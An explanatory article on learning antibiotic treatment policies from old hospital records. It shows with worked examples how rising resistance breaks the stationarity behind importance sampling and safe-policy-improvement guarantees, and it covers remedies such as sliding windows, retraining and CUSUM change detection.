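# Learning medical treatment rules from old records when pathogens change, with antibiotic resistance as the main case

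## Learning treatment rules from past patient records

Machine learning can turn a hospital's records of past patients into a rule that recommends treatments for new ones. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) describes such rules for sepsis, mechanical ventilation, cancer and epilepsy. Researchers have also built them for choosing antibiotics. The approach depends on future patients responding to treatment as past patients did. This often fails with antibiotics because bacteria evolve resistance to drugs that used to kill them or stop their growth. A rule learned from several years of records may therefore recommend a drug that no longer works for many of the hospital's patients.

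Boominathan, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes*, built an antibiotic recommender from the records of two Boston hospitals. It chooses among four drugs for women with uncomplicated urinary tract infections. Nitrofurantoin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are first-line treatments that act on a narrow range of bacteria. Ciprofloxacin and levofloxacin act on a broad range, and doctors try to hold them in reserve because overuse promotes resistance. The recommender learned from 11,865 samples from 2007 to 2013, and the researchers tested it on 3,941 samples from 2014 to 2016. Between the two periods, the share of samples resistant to ciprofloxacin rose from 5.3% to 6.4%, and to levofloxacin from 5.1% to 6.5%, while resistance to the first-line drugs hardly changed. Despite these small changes, versions of the recommender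 chose a drug that the bacteria resisted in about 9% of cases, compared with 11.9% for the doctors, without using more of the broad drugs.

The gap between records and use can be much longer. *Algorithmic antibiotic decision-making in urinary tract infection* (Howard, Green and colleagues, 2026) presents a recommender for 13 antibiotics trained on Boston hospital records from 2008 to 2019. The newest records were about six years old when the paper appeared, and more than two fifths of the patients whose data informed the resistance predictions were from 2008 to 2010.

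An *episode* is one complete course of care, from the first decision to the outcome. In the Boston records, it is one woman with one infection. A *policy* is a rule that says which treatment to give, or with what probability, for each patient state. The state is the information in the record at the time of the decision, such as the patient's age, earlier infections and recent antibiotics. The *behaviour policy* is the prescribing practice that produced the records, here the habits of Boston's doctors from 2007 to 2013. The *baseline policy* is the existing practice that a new policy must not do worse than. The two are often the same, but they can differ when prescribing habits change. Boston's doctors gave nitrofurantoin to 15.9% of the women in the earlier period and 34.5% in the later one, so a policy trained on the earlier records had to improve on prescribing habits that differed from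 those in its training data.

Many learning systems improve by trying actions and adjusting to the results. A system that learned to prescribe this way would have to give some patients drugs that it had little reason to think would work, just to find out whether they did. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) warn in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that this might be "prohibitively dangerous", and they rule out letting a partly trained policy treat patients. In *offline learning*, or batch learning, the system instead learns a policy from a fixed set of records, without trying treatments on new patients. Most research on sequential treatment decisions uses offline learning, and Zhao gives the same reason for it.

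### Choosing an antibiotic before the test results

A doctor who suspects a bacterial infection can seldom wait to find out which drugs will work. The laboratory must first grow bacteria from the patient's sample and then test them against each antibiotic, which is called susceptibility testing. Weiss and Basu (2026), in *Point-Counterpoint*, give 48 to 54 hours as the usual time for conventional testing and 4.5 to 8 hours for newer rapid machines. In the meantime, the doctor starts *empirical treatment*, an antibiotic chosen before the bacteria's susceptibility is known. Faster machines shorten the wait but don't eliminate it, because a blood culture can need up to five days of incubation before there is anything to test. For many outpatients with a simple urinary infection, nobody takes a culture.

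Doctors who must choose early can at least consult the local *resistance rate*, the share of tested bacterial samples that an antibiotic no longer works against. An *antibiogram* lists these rates by bacterium and drug for a hospital or region, though most hospitals list the percentage of samples that are still susceptible instead. Hospitals usually compile it once a year. They count only the first sample of each species from each patient, and typically leave out bacteria with fewer than 30 samples. Under one common rule of thumb, doctors use a drug for empirical treatment only if at least 90% of samples are susceptible to it.

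An antibiogram for 2025 guides prescribing through 2026, and by December 2026 some of its samples are almost two years old. Weiss and Basu argue against antibiograms partly because yearly updates come too slowly to catch a rapid shift in resistance.

A trained recommender uses the same kind of evidence as the antibiogram, but it estimates the chance of resistance from each patient's history instead of giving one figure for all patients with a given bacterium. In the Boston data, for example, earlier resistance to trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole was the leading reason to recommend nitrofurantoin instead. *A decision algorithm to promote outpatient antimicrobial stewardship*, by Kanjilal, Oberst and colleagues, applied a similar recommender to 3,629 patients from 2014 to 2016. It would have used second-line drugs 67% less often than the doctors did. Unless someone updates it, though, a recommender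 whose records stop in 2013 has a worse problem with outdated data than the antibiogram does.

### Estimating a new policy from old records

Before a hospital adopts a new policy, it needs some idea of how well the policy would work. Boominathan and colleagues could estimate part of this directly from the records, because the laboratory had tested every sample in their data against all four drugs. For each woman, they looked up whether the bacteria were susceptible to the drug the new policy would have chosen, regardless of what her doctor had prescribed.

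Most outcomes do not allow this, because the record shows them only for the drug the patient took. Examples are recovery, toxic reactions and *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut infection that can follow antibiotic treatment. *Off-policy evaluation* addresses this gap by using records made under one policy to estimate how well another would do. In *Kernel weighted importance sampling for off-policy evaluation in contextual bandits*, Spear, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) describe the clinical question as how a new policy would have performed on patients who were not treated under it.

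One standard technique is *importance sampling*, which reweights each recorded episode by how much more or less likely the new policy was to take the recorded action. When an episode contains a single decision, the weight is a ratio of two probabilities, as *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) sets out, and the estimate is the average of the weighted outcomes:

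$$\hat{V}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(a_i \mid s_i)}{\pi_b(a_i \mid s_i)}\, r_i$$

Here *n* is the number of episodes, *s<sub>i</sub>* is the state of patient *i*, *a<sub>i</sub>* is the treatment the patient received, and *r<sub>i</sub>* is the outcome, for instance 1 for a cure and 0 for a failure. The new policy is π and the behaviour policy is π<sub>b</sub>.

Suppose three patients have identical records. The behaviour policy gave each a two-thirds chance of receiving drug A and a one-third chance of drug B. The new policy swaps the two probabilities.

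| Patient | Drug received | Outcome | Old probability | New probability | Weight | Weighted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Cured (1) | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | A | Not cured (0) | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | B | Cured (1) | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2 | 2 |

The weighted outcomes add up to 2.5, and dividing by three gives an estimated cure rate of 83% for the new policy. The doctors cured two of the three patients, or 67%. The new policy looks better because it favours drug B, which cured the one patient who received it. Three patients are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the calculation is the same for a larger set of records.

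When an episode has several decisions, the weight is the product of the ratios at every step (Brunskill, 2018, *Lecture 12*), and it can become extreme. Over ten decisions, a ratio of 2 at each step gives a weight of 1,024, and a ratio of one half gives less than a thousandth. A few patients can then determine the result. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) reports that for one sepsis policy, a cohort of 3,855 patients provided only as much information as a few dozen would. This is less of a problem for empirical treatment, which often involves only one choice of drug.

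Importance sampling also requires that doctors sometimes gave similar patients each drug that the new policy might give them. Otherwise, there are no records to reweight. The records must also include whatever influenced the doctors' choices. Gottesman and colleagues use the example of severely ill sepsis patients, who may receive fluids earlier than others and still fare worse. An analysis that doesn't account for how ill they were will wrongly attribute their worse outcomes to the fluids.

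The estimate also requires *stationarity*, the assumption that the same treatment in the same patient state has the same chances of each outcome in every episode, past or future. The formula's ratio corrects for a different choice of drug, but the formula uses the outcomes exactly as the hospital recorded them. Suppose resistance has risen and drug B now cures only one such patient in four, while drug A still cures half. The new policy would then cure about 33% of patients, but the estimate from the old records would still be 83%, however many old records it used. A statistical safety test applied to the estimate can allow for chance variation in those records, but it also assumes stationarity.

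### Three shifts that often share a name

Researchers use the terms "distributional shift" and "dataset shift" for several mismatches between the data a system learned from and the conditions it operates in. Three of these matter for treatment policies, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

Levine and colleagues use "distributional shift" to mean the difference between the behaviour policy and the new policy. A policy that departs from what doctors did will bring patients into states that the records barely cover, where its mistakes can accumulate. In the theoretical case they analyse, the best available bound on the number of mistakes grows with the square of the number of decisions in an episode. If the system can collect new data under its own policy, the bound grows only in proportion to the number of decisions. This problem would remain even if the bacteria did not change,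 and it is the one that importance sampling addresses, as long as old and new choices overlap.

Data also shift between hospitals. Saria and Subbaswamy (2019), in *Tutorial*, cite a model that diagnosed pneumonia well from chest X-rays at the hospital where its developers trained it but did significantly worse at two other hospital networks. *Generalizable machine learning models for rapid antimicrobial resistance prediction* reports that models that predict resistance from mass spectrometry, a method that identifies bacteria by the masses of their molecules, also lose accuracy on data from other hospitals or periods. Users may not notice, because the wrong predictions can come with high confidence.

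*Drift* is any change between earlier and later episodes in who the patients are or how they respond. A hospital faces drift when it applies a policy learned from its own old records to its new patients after resistance has risen. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* treats differences over time and between sites as forms of one problem, and the mathematics is similar, but in practice they differ in what a hospital can check. It can test a policy from elsewhere on its own recent records before adopting it, but it has no records of next year's patients. It also cannot rerun the past to see how resistance might otherwise have developed. In *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments*, Chandak, Shankar and colleagues (2023) raise this difficulty for healthcare in particular, since public health has a single long history.

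The usual way of testing a model can hide drift completely. If researchers split ten years of records at random into a training half and a test half, both halves cover every year about equally, so the model is never tested on a period it wasn't trained on. Zhao therefore recommends splitting by date, as the Boston group did.

The move towards nitrofurantoin in Boston changed the behaviour policy, which is how doctors prescribe. Importance sampling can adjust for such a change if each episode's weight uses the prescribing probabilities of its own period, and Chandak and colleagues allow for a different behaviour policy in every episode. No such adjustment is available for a change in how patients respond, such as when a drug stops working.

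### What drift changes

Drift can alter the mix of patients, the resistance rate, or the outcome of a drug in patients whose records look the same. These changes overlap, and a resistance rate alone does not show which has occurred. For example, 10% of infections might resist a certain drug among patients with no history of resistance, and 40% among patients with such a history. If the second group makes up a fifth of all patients, the overall resistance rate is 16%. If it grows to two fifths, the overall rate rises to 22%, although the rate within each group is unchanged. With the original mix, the overall rate would also reach 22% if resistance in the first group rose from 10% to 17.5%.

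In the first situation, the recommender's predictions for individual patients are still right, and only estimates of its average performance need correcting for the new mix of patients. In the second, it keeps predicting a 10% risk for patients whose risk is now 17.5%, and nothing in their records distinguishes them from earlier patients. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* calls a change in the incoming data "covariate shift" and a change in the relation between those data and the outcome "concept drift". Rising resistance can cause either, but concept drift is more dangerous because the patients' records look the same as before.

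Recorded resistance rates can also change when the bacteria have not. Laboratories classify bacteria as susceptible or resistant using a threshold called the clinical breakpoint, and the bodies that set breakpoints revise them from time to time. A revision can make the resistance rate jump unless someone reclassifies the older results. Weiss and Basu describe this reclassification as laborious and not routine.

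Drift also varies in speed. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* contrasts a slow rise in life expectancy with the rapid fall in deaths from an infectious disease after vaccination begins. Resistance can also increase gradually over years or suddenly with a single outbreak.

### Passive, active and mixed change

*Passive change* is change that would have happened whichever drugs the policy prescribed, such as when patients from another hospital bring in a resistant strain.

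*Active change* comes from the policy's own treatments. If the policy assigns most patients the same drug, the strains that survive that drug gain an advantage, and later patients are more likely to carry them. Old records may be little help in predicting the size of this effect, because doctors distributed their prescriptions differently then.

Mixed change, which Chandak and colleagues call hybrid, has both kinds of cause at once. Healthcare is one of their examples, because its infrastructure changes for outside reasons while public health also changes with the treatments on offer. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a review of learning in changing environments, finds that researchers study mixed change less often than the other two kinds, but that it is probably the closest to many real applications.

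## How a safety guarantee fails when resistance rises

A new policy can look better than existing practice because a few patients in the old records did well by chance. In *safe policy improvement*, a hospital guards against this by keeping its baseline policy unless the records give strong evidence that the new one is at least as good. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) turned this rule into a test with a limit on its error rate. A more general version appeared in *Science* in 2019, and the website Seldonian ML lists insulin dosing and sepsis treatment among its uses.

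### The 2015 safety test

The user chooses two numbers in advance. One is the lowest acceptable performance, which for a hospital would usually be the cure rate of its baseline policy. The other is δ, the highest acceptable chance of adopting a policy that falls short of that. Thomas and colleagues set δ to 5% in their experiments. The procedure has four steps:

1. Put one fifth of the recorded episodes in a training set and the rest in a test set.
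2. Search the training set for a single candidate policy that seems likely to do well and to pass the test.
3. Apply importance sampling to the test set to compute a *lower confidence bound* for the candidate. This is a deliberately cautious estimate, with at most a probability δ of being higher than the candidate's true performance.
4. Adopt the candidate if the bound reaches the lowest acceptable performance. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found" and keep the baseline policy.

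The split matters because a search tends to pick policies that look good by luck. Suppose a hospital tests two bad policies on the same records, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one passes can be as high as 10%, and a real search may compare thousands of policies. Thomas and colleagues avoid this problem by using the test set to check only one candidate.

The resulting *safety guarantee* is:

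$$\Pr\big(V(\text{alg}(D)) \ge V(\pi_0)\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

Here *D* is the set of records, alg(*D*) is the policy that the procedure returns, π<sub>0</sub> is the baseline policy, and *V* is a policy's expected outcome, such as its cure rate. The probability refers to chance variation in the records. If many hospitals with the same kind of patients each ran the procedure with δ = 0.05, at most about 5% would end up with a policy worse than their baseline. Hospitals whose candidate policy fails the test keep π<sub>0</sub>, so they meet the condition automatically.

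The limit δ applies to a single test. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement"* (Thomas, 2017) corrects the original paper by noting that over *k* tests, the chance of accepting at least one bad policy can reach *k*δ. A hospital that ran a test with a 5% limit every year for five years could therefore have up to a 25% chance of accepting at least one bad policy, even if its patients and their bacteria did not change.

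There are several ways to compute the lower bound. Brunskill gives a simple one, based on Hoeffding's inequality:

$$L=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}X_i-b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

*X<sub>i</sub>* is the outcome of episode *i*, weighted by importance sampling, and *b* is the largest possible weighted outcome. The formula subtracts a safety margin from the average weighted outcome in the records. Quadrupling the number of episodes halves the margin.

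A large *b* makes the margin wider, which is a serious problem when episodes contain many decisions. Brunskill's example is Mountain Car, a standard simulated task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to get up a hill. With 100,000 episodes, the bound was millions below zero, although the policy's true performance was 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. Thomas and colleagues therefore cap unusually large weighted outcomes. Capping can only lower the average, so the result is still a valid lower bound. In their own Mountain Car experiments, the procedure wrongly declared a policy safe less than 0.6% of the time, under the 5% they allowed. But these experiments didn't test the procedure under changing conditions, because the simulated car and hill work the same way in every episode.

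### Methods that fall back on existing practice

The 2015 test accepts or rejects a whole policy, while other methods decide separately for each treatment in each patient state. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) introduced SPIBB, which counts how often each treatment appears in the records for each state. Where the count is below a threshold, the new policy copies the baseline policy's probability of giving that treatment. Among the other treatments, it can choose whichever looks best. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) describes SPIBB as one of the most commonly used methods of safe policy improvement.

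Falling back to the baseline greatly reduces the amount of data needed. Without it, by a formula from Laroche and colleagues, a policy with ten patient states, two drugs and one decision per episode would need more than 40,000 records for each drug in each state. That many records would guarantee, with 95% confidence, only that the new cure rate is at most five percentage points below the baseline.

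*Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (Sharma, Benac and colleagues, 2024) proposes changing even less. Its method recommends a treatment only if enough similar patients in the records received it and those patients did at least as well as similar patients overall. Otherwise, it defers to the doctor. On intensive care records of patients with low blood pressure, it deferred more than 95% of the time.

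These methods are only as safe as the practice they fall back on. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) make this point about SPIBB in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, and add a filter that removes actions too likely to lead to states known to be unsafe. But the filter estimates those risks from the same records, and its guarantee applies only to the process that produced those records.

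### From past patients to the next one

A hospital wants to know how a policy will do for its next patients, but the lower bound comes from its past ones. To see the gap, let *V<sub>i</sub>*(π) be the expected outcome of policy π under the conditions of episode *i*. When resistance to a drug rises, *V<sub>i</sub>* falls over time for any policy that relies on it. Hoeffding's inequality requires the episodes to be independent and their weighted outcomes to stay within fixed limits, but it does not require every episode to have the same expected outcome. So even when resistance is rising, the following holds with a probability of at least 1 − δ:

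$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}V_i(\pi)\ \ge\ L$$

The left side is the policy's average performance over the *n* past episodes. What the hospital needs is a statement about the next episode:

$$V_{n+1}(\pi)\ \ge\ V_{n+1}(\pi_0)$$

Under stationarity, *V<sub>i</sub>* is the same in every episode, so the past average equals the next value and a bound on one is a bound on the other. Without stationarity, a bound on the past average can be correct and still not apply to the value for the hospital's next patient.

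Thomas and colleagues warn that their guarantees are only approximate when this assumption does not hold exactly. They add that in a changing environment, this error may matter much more than the error from the statistical shortcuts in some versions of their test. *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) compares assuming stationarity to drawing a horizontal line through a policy's performance over time. It restates the guarantee for a particular future episode. The baseline policy's performance is then also uncertain, because resistance to the drugs it uses may rise too. The 2015 test compares the candidate with a fixed number, which can also go out of date.

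### A drug that passes the test and then fails

An invented hospital treats one kind of infection with two drugs, A and B, which are unrelated to the drugs in the earlier three-patient example. The baseline policy is the hospital's guideline, which recommends B for everyone. In practice, 400 patients a year receive A and 400 receive B, for reasons unrelated to how ill they are. Drug B cures 80% of the patients who take it every year, but resistance to drug A is rising.

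| Year | Cured by A | Cured by B | A's lead in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 380 of 400 (95%) | 320 of 400 (80%) | +15 |
| 2 | 368 of 400 (92%) | 320 of 400 (80%) | +12 |
| 3 | 352 of 400 (88%) | 320 of 400 (80%) | +8 |
| 4 | 332 of 400 (83%) | 320 of 400 (80%) | +3 |
| 5 | 308 of 400 (77%) | 320 of 400 (80%) | −3 |
| All five | 1,740 of 2,000 (87%) | 1,600 of 2,000 (80%) | +7 |

The candidate policy is to give A to everyone. Because the hospital has only this one candidate and does not need to search for it, it can use all the records for the test. Over the five years, A leads by 7 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how much this figure would typically vary by chance, is:

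$$\sqrt{\frac{0.87\times 0.13}{2000}+\frac{0.80\times 0.20}{2000}}\approx 0.0117$$

The standard error is about 1.17 percentage points. For a one-sided 95% bound, the hospital subtracts 1.645 standard errors from the lead, which gives 7 − 1.9 = 5.1 points. The bound is well above zero, so A passes.

A also passes the more cautious test based on Hoeffding's inequality. Each patient who received A has a weight of 2, because the new policy would always give A and the doctors gave it half the time. Patients who received B have a weight of 0. With 4,000 episodes and *b* = 2, the margin is 3.9 points, so the lower bound on A's cure rate is 83.1%, still above B's 80%.

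The hospital adopts the new policy at the start of year six. Resistance continues to rise, and A now cures 70% of patients, while B would cure 80%. Among the hospital's 800 patients that year, the policy that passed the safety test leads to 80 more treatment failures than B would have.

The 5% risk that the hospital accepted was the risk that A would look better in the records than it really was, purely by chance. That did not happen here, since A really did cure about 87% of patients over those five years. If the same five years were repeated many times, with the same underlying cure rates but different luck for individual patients, A would pass almost every time, and it would always do worse than B in year six. The actual error rate is therefore close to 100%, even though the stated rate is at most 5%.

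The calculation also ignores the order of the years, because it uses only the totals. If A's cure rate had risen from 77% to 95% instead of falling, the total number of cures and the bound would be the same. A doctor looking at the table would notice that A had already fallen behind in year five.

More data from the same five years makes the hospital more confident in the wrong answer. With four times as many patients in each year, the lower bound on A's lead rises from 5.1 to 6.0 points, and with a hundred times as many, it rises to 6.8. The bound approaches 7 points, while the true difference in year six is −10. Adding older records can mislead the hospital even more. If it added five earlier years in which A cured 96% of patients, A's average lead would grow to 11.5 points and the lower bound to 10.2.

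Drift is much faster in the example than in the Boston records, and a change as small as Boston's would not reverse a 7-point lead. The test chooses the wrong drug only if drift is large enough to reverse the ranking of the two policies, and a smaller lead takes less drift to reverse. In simulations by Chandak and colleagues, a test that assumed stationarity accepted worse policies well over 5% of the time.

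### Why staying close to recorded practice does not help

Making the new policy more cautious, so that it departs from what doctors did only where records are plentiful, would not prevent the failure in the example, because the drug that fails has plenty of records. Half of the hospital's patients, 2,000 people, took A. SPIBB would therefore not fall back on what the doctors did. Sharma and colleagues' method would recommend A, because A has many records and its 87% cure rate is higher than the 83.5% for all patients together. Conservative offline learning marks down treatments that are rare in the records, so it would not mark down A either.

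All these methods treat a lack of records as the sign of danger. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ni, Jain and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes uncertainty due to limited data from the possibility that the environment changes after the data are collected. A hospital can measure the first by counting records, but the count for A would be the same whether A's cure rate was about to fall to 70% or return to 95%. Zhao also warns that caution built into an algorithm is not "a certificate of clinical safety".

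Switching only partly can still limit the damage. If the hospital moved halfway from its guideline to the new policy, giving each drug to half its patients, it would cure 75% of them in year six. That is 5 points worse than using B alone, while a full switch would be 10 points worse. But the halfway switch would also lose half the benefit in cases where the new drug really was better.

### Why every remedy needs an assumption

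A better statistical test on the same records cannot solve this problem in general. Two hospitals could have the same five years of records shown in the table and still differ in year six. At the first, A's cure rate falls to 70%, while at the second, the resistant strain dies out and A cures 95% of patients. Any procedure that uses only the records must treat the two hospitals alike. Switching to A would harm patients at the first hospital, and keeping B would deny patients at the second a better drug. Collecting more records from the same five years would not help, because they would fit both outcomes equally well.

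Chandak and colleagues point out that if the environment can change arbitrarily, a policy's future performance could be anything between the best and worst possible outcomes, regardless of the past data. A hospital can always meet the guarantee by never changing its policy, but this neither improves the policy nor protects patients from rising resistance. A hospital that keeps using B after it stops working still meets the guarantee, because it does no worse than its baseline.

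The same limit applies throughout machine learning. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) calls the problem of making predictions under new conditions unsolvable without assumptions. It suggests that a good assumption should be approximately true in real problems and strong enough to improve the results. Stationarity is easily strong enough, but it is often not even approximately true when bacteria are evolving. The assumption that cure rates will stay between 0% and 100% is always true, but too weak to improve the results.

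Recent theoretical work replaces stationarity with other assumptions or with new information. *Adaptive Estimation and Optimal Control in Offline Contextual MDPs without Stationarity* (2026) adds explicit conditions on the gap between the old data and the new. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) allows the environment's response to actions to change arbitrarily, but its method uses examples of behaviour from the new environment and can stop acting when it can no longer rely on what it has learned. A hospital could do something similar by collecting recent test results and handing uncertain cases back to doctors, but it would need more than its old records.

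The five main approaches to drift each depend on a different assumption. Frequent retraining requires that little changes between the latest records and the next update, while forecasting requires that past trends continue smoothly. Preparing for the worst depends on the real change staying within the range planned for. Modelling the effect of prescribing requires a model that captures how treatment drives resistance. Testing on new patients requires that conditions during the test last long enough for the results to be useful.

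## The case for frequent retraining and monitoring

The simplest way for a hospital to handle drift is to retrain its policy regularly, monitor how patients do and keep a safe fallback. Resistance usually rises slowly, the argument goes, so a policy trained on recent records will still be roughly right when the hospital uses it. With these measures, the hospital doesn't need to predict future resistance or model how it spreads. In Boston, resistance to ciprofloxacin rose by about one percentage point between the study's two periods, so little would have changed between one update and the next.

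Hospitals already replace their antibiograms every year. Supporters of retraining want to update recommenders more often than that, with an alarm for sudden changes between updates.

Models tend to get worse when nobody updates them. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) combined four common types of model with 32 datasets, trained each combination on one year of data, and tested it at randomly chosen later dates. Accuracy fell with age in 91% of the 128 combinations. Some models declined gradually, while others worked well for a long time and then failed abruptly, even though the researchers had excluded datasets with sudden changes. The data covered hospital waiting times, weather, flight delays and share prices, so the 91% figure can't be applied to antibiotics. But the abrupt failures are a reason to monitor models as well as retrain them on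 a schedule.

### Which records to keep

A *sliding window* keeps only the records from the most recent period, such as the last 12 months. In the example of drugs A and B, where A's cure rate was falling and B's held at 80%, the length of the window determines which drug looks better at the end of year five.

| Records used | Cured by A | Cured by B | Better drug on these records | Standard error of the difference |
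|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 5 | 77% | 80% | B | 2.9 points |
| Years 4–5 | 80% | 80% | Tie | 2.0 points |
| Years 3–5 | 82.7% | 80% | A | 1.6 points |
| All five | 87% | 80% | A | 1.2 points |

Only the one-year window favours B, the right choice for year six, but it also gives the least precise estimate. The standard error is about as large as the difference between the treatments, so if the true cure rates that year were 77% for A and 80% for B, A would still appear better by chance about 15% of the time.

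A safety test protects against that kind of luck. With one year of records, A would need a lead of about 4.8 points to pass at the 95% level, and a drug that is really 3 points worse would almost never reach it. But a hospital that uses the test with short windows will also miss some real improvements. Suppose a new drug cured 85% of patients every year, against 80% for the old one. It would pass more than 99% of the time with five years of records, but only about 60% of the time with one.

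Down-weighting keeps the old records that a window would drop, but counts them for less as they age. If each year counts half as much as the year after it, A's weighted cure rate is 81.5%, and the hospital still makes the wrong choice. If each year counts a quarter as much, the rate is 78.9%, and the hospital correctly chooses B. This second scheme is about as precise as 1.7 years of unweighted records, so it gets the right answer with somewhat more data than the one-year window. But nobody could have known in advance how much less to count the older records.

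In *DARLING*, Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026) criticize windows, down-weighting and restarts at fixed intervals because their settings depend on how often or how much the environment changes, which the user seldom knows. They instead propose keeping all records until a statistical test detects a change, then starting again without the old ones.

### How often to retrain

Frequent updates keep a policy's records fresher, but the length of the window limits how fresh they can be. While a policy is in use, the average age of its records is half the length of the window plus half the time between updates. For a one-year window updated once a year, the average age is one year. If A's cure rate is falling by 6 points a year, as it did between years four and five, its estimated cure rate will be 6 points too high on average. Updating the same window every month reduces the error to a little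 over 3 points. A three-month window updated monthly would reduce it to about 1 point, but with only 100 patients per drug, the standard error of the difference in cure rates would be 5.8 points.

The risks of repeated safety tests also add up. If each test has a 5% limit on the chance of accepting a bad policy, monthly tests could give a hospital up to a 60% chance of accepting at least one within a year. To keep the yearly risk at 5%, the hospital could divide the limit for each test by 12, but a drug would then need a lead of about 7.7 points on one year of records, instead of 4.8. The hospital can avoid this by updating its resistance estimates every month and testing a new policy only once or twice a year. However, a policy that uses those estimates will change its recommendations whenever they change.

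In *full retraining*, developers fit a new model from scratch to the chosen records. In *incremental retraining*, they adjust the existing model using only the new ones. Incremental retraining takes less computation, which matters for large models and constant streams of data, but most antibiotic recommenders are small enough to refit overnight. Full retraining also lets developers remove old records completely. After a laboratory revises its breakpoints, for example, it can reclassify earlier samples, and developers can refit the model to the corrected data. An incrementally trained model would keep traces of the old classification that would be hard to measure.

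Incremental methods often come with mathematical guarantees, but *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) points out that many of these cover only average performance over long periods. A model can meet such a guarantee and still perform very badly for a month. The paper proposes monitoring the updating procedure, so that updates handle slow change and an alarm catches sudden drops in performance.

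### HIV records sorted by date

Researchers who predict the success of HIV drug combinations faced a similar problem well before most work on antibiotic recommenders. HIV also evolves resistance, and when a patient's combination stops working, another must be chosen from hundreds of possibilities. In *History distribution matching method for predicting effectiveness of HIV combination therapies*, Bogojeska used 6,537 treatment records from a European database covering 1988 to 2008. She trained the model on the oldest 3,596 records, tuned it on the next 1,634, and tested it on the newest 1,307.

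Treatment succeeded in 69% of the training records, 79% of the tuning records and 83% of the test records. This drift favoured patients, because doctors had better drugs and more experience with them. A model that reproduced the success rate of its training records would have been too pessimistic, and might have steered doctors away from combinations that now worked. Tuning on newer records is a compromise between keeping and discarding old data, because the old records still supply most of the information but the settings are those that work best on more recent patients.

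Bogojeska's method grouped patients by the sequence of treatments they had received and trained a model for each group on all the records, weighted by how relevant they were to that group rather than how recent they were. Bogojeska, Stöckel and colleagues (2012), in *History-alignment models for bias-aware prediction of virological response to HIV combination therapy*, trained a separate model for every patient in the test set. Both methods predicted significantly better than the usual approach for patients with long treatment histories and for rare drug combinations.

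Giving more weight to records with similar treatment histories makes sense for HIV, because resistance builds up within each patient. Mutations from earlier treatments survive in hidden reserves of the virus and can return when the drugs change, so an old record of someone with the same treatment history may be more useful than a recent record of someone starting treatment. But many resistant bacteria spread from person to person, so two patients with identical histories can carry different strains if they fall ill five years apart. The HIV work supports testing by date, but its weighting scheme would not be enough for a hospital where the local strains are changing.

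### Detecting a sudden change

A hospital that retrains once a year needs some way to notice a resistant strain that arrives in March. One of the oldest methods is the *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, a running total of the evidence that something has changed. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in the 1950s for industrial quality control. Suppose 10% of samples normally resist a drug, and the hospital wants to know quickly if the rate has risen to 25%. The procedure has four steps:

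1. Start the total at zero.
2. Add 0.92 for each resistant sample, and subtract 0.18 for each susceptible one.
3. If the total falls below zero, reset it to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the total reaches a threshold, here 6.9.

In symbols, the total after sample *n* is:

$$Z_n=\max\left(0,\; Z_{n-1}+\ln\frac{p_1(x_n)}{p_0(x_n)}\right)$$

Here *p*<sub>1</sub>(*x<sub>n</sub>*) is the probability of the laboratory's result if the resistance rate is 25%, and *p*<sub>0</sub>(*x<sub>n</sub>*) is its probability if the rate is 10%. A resistant sample is 2.5 times as likely at the higher rate, so it adds the natural logarithm of 2.5, about 0.92, to the total. A susceptible sample is slightly less likely at the higher rate, so it lowers the total a little. Without the reset, a long period of low resistance would push the total far below zero, and evidence of a real change would first have to bring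 it back to zero.

While the resistance rate stays at 10%, the total tends to fall, and the resets keep it near zero. Once the rate is 25%, each sample adds an average of 0.25 × 0.92 − 0.75 × 0.18, or about 0.092. Dividing 6.9 by 0.092 gives an average of about 75 samples before the alarm. Collecting them takes under two weeks at 50 samples a week, but about 15 weeks at a small hospital with five a week. Conventional susceptibility testing adds about two days in either case.

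A lower threshold gives faster detection but more false alarms. According to *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019), CUSUM achieves the best possible trade-off between detection speed and false alarms. With a threshold of 6.9 and these resistance rates, a false alarm occurs roughly once in 20,000 samples, or every eight years at 50 samples a week. The small hospital could lower its threshold to 4.6 and detect the change in about 10 weeks instead of 15, while still having a false alarm only about once in eight years.

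A large hospital has less room to do this because it would run many of these totals at once. Ten drugs and five common bacteria would require 50 totals, one for each pair. If each total received 50 samples a week, the hospital would have a false alarm about every eight weeks, even at the higher threshold, and doctors who get used to false alarms may ignore a real one.

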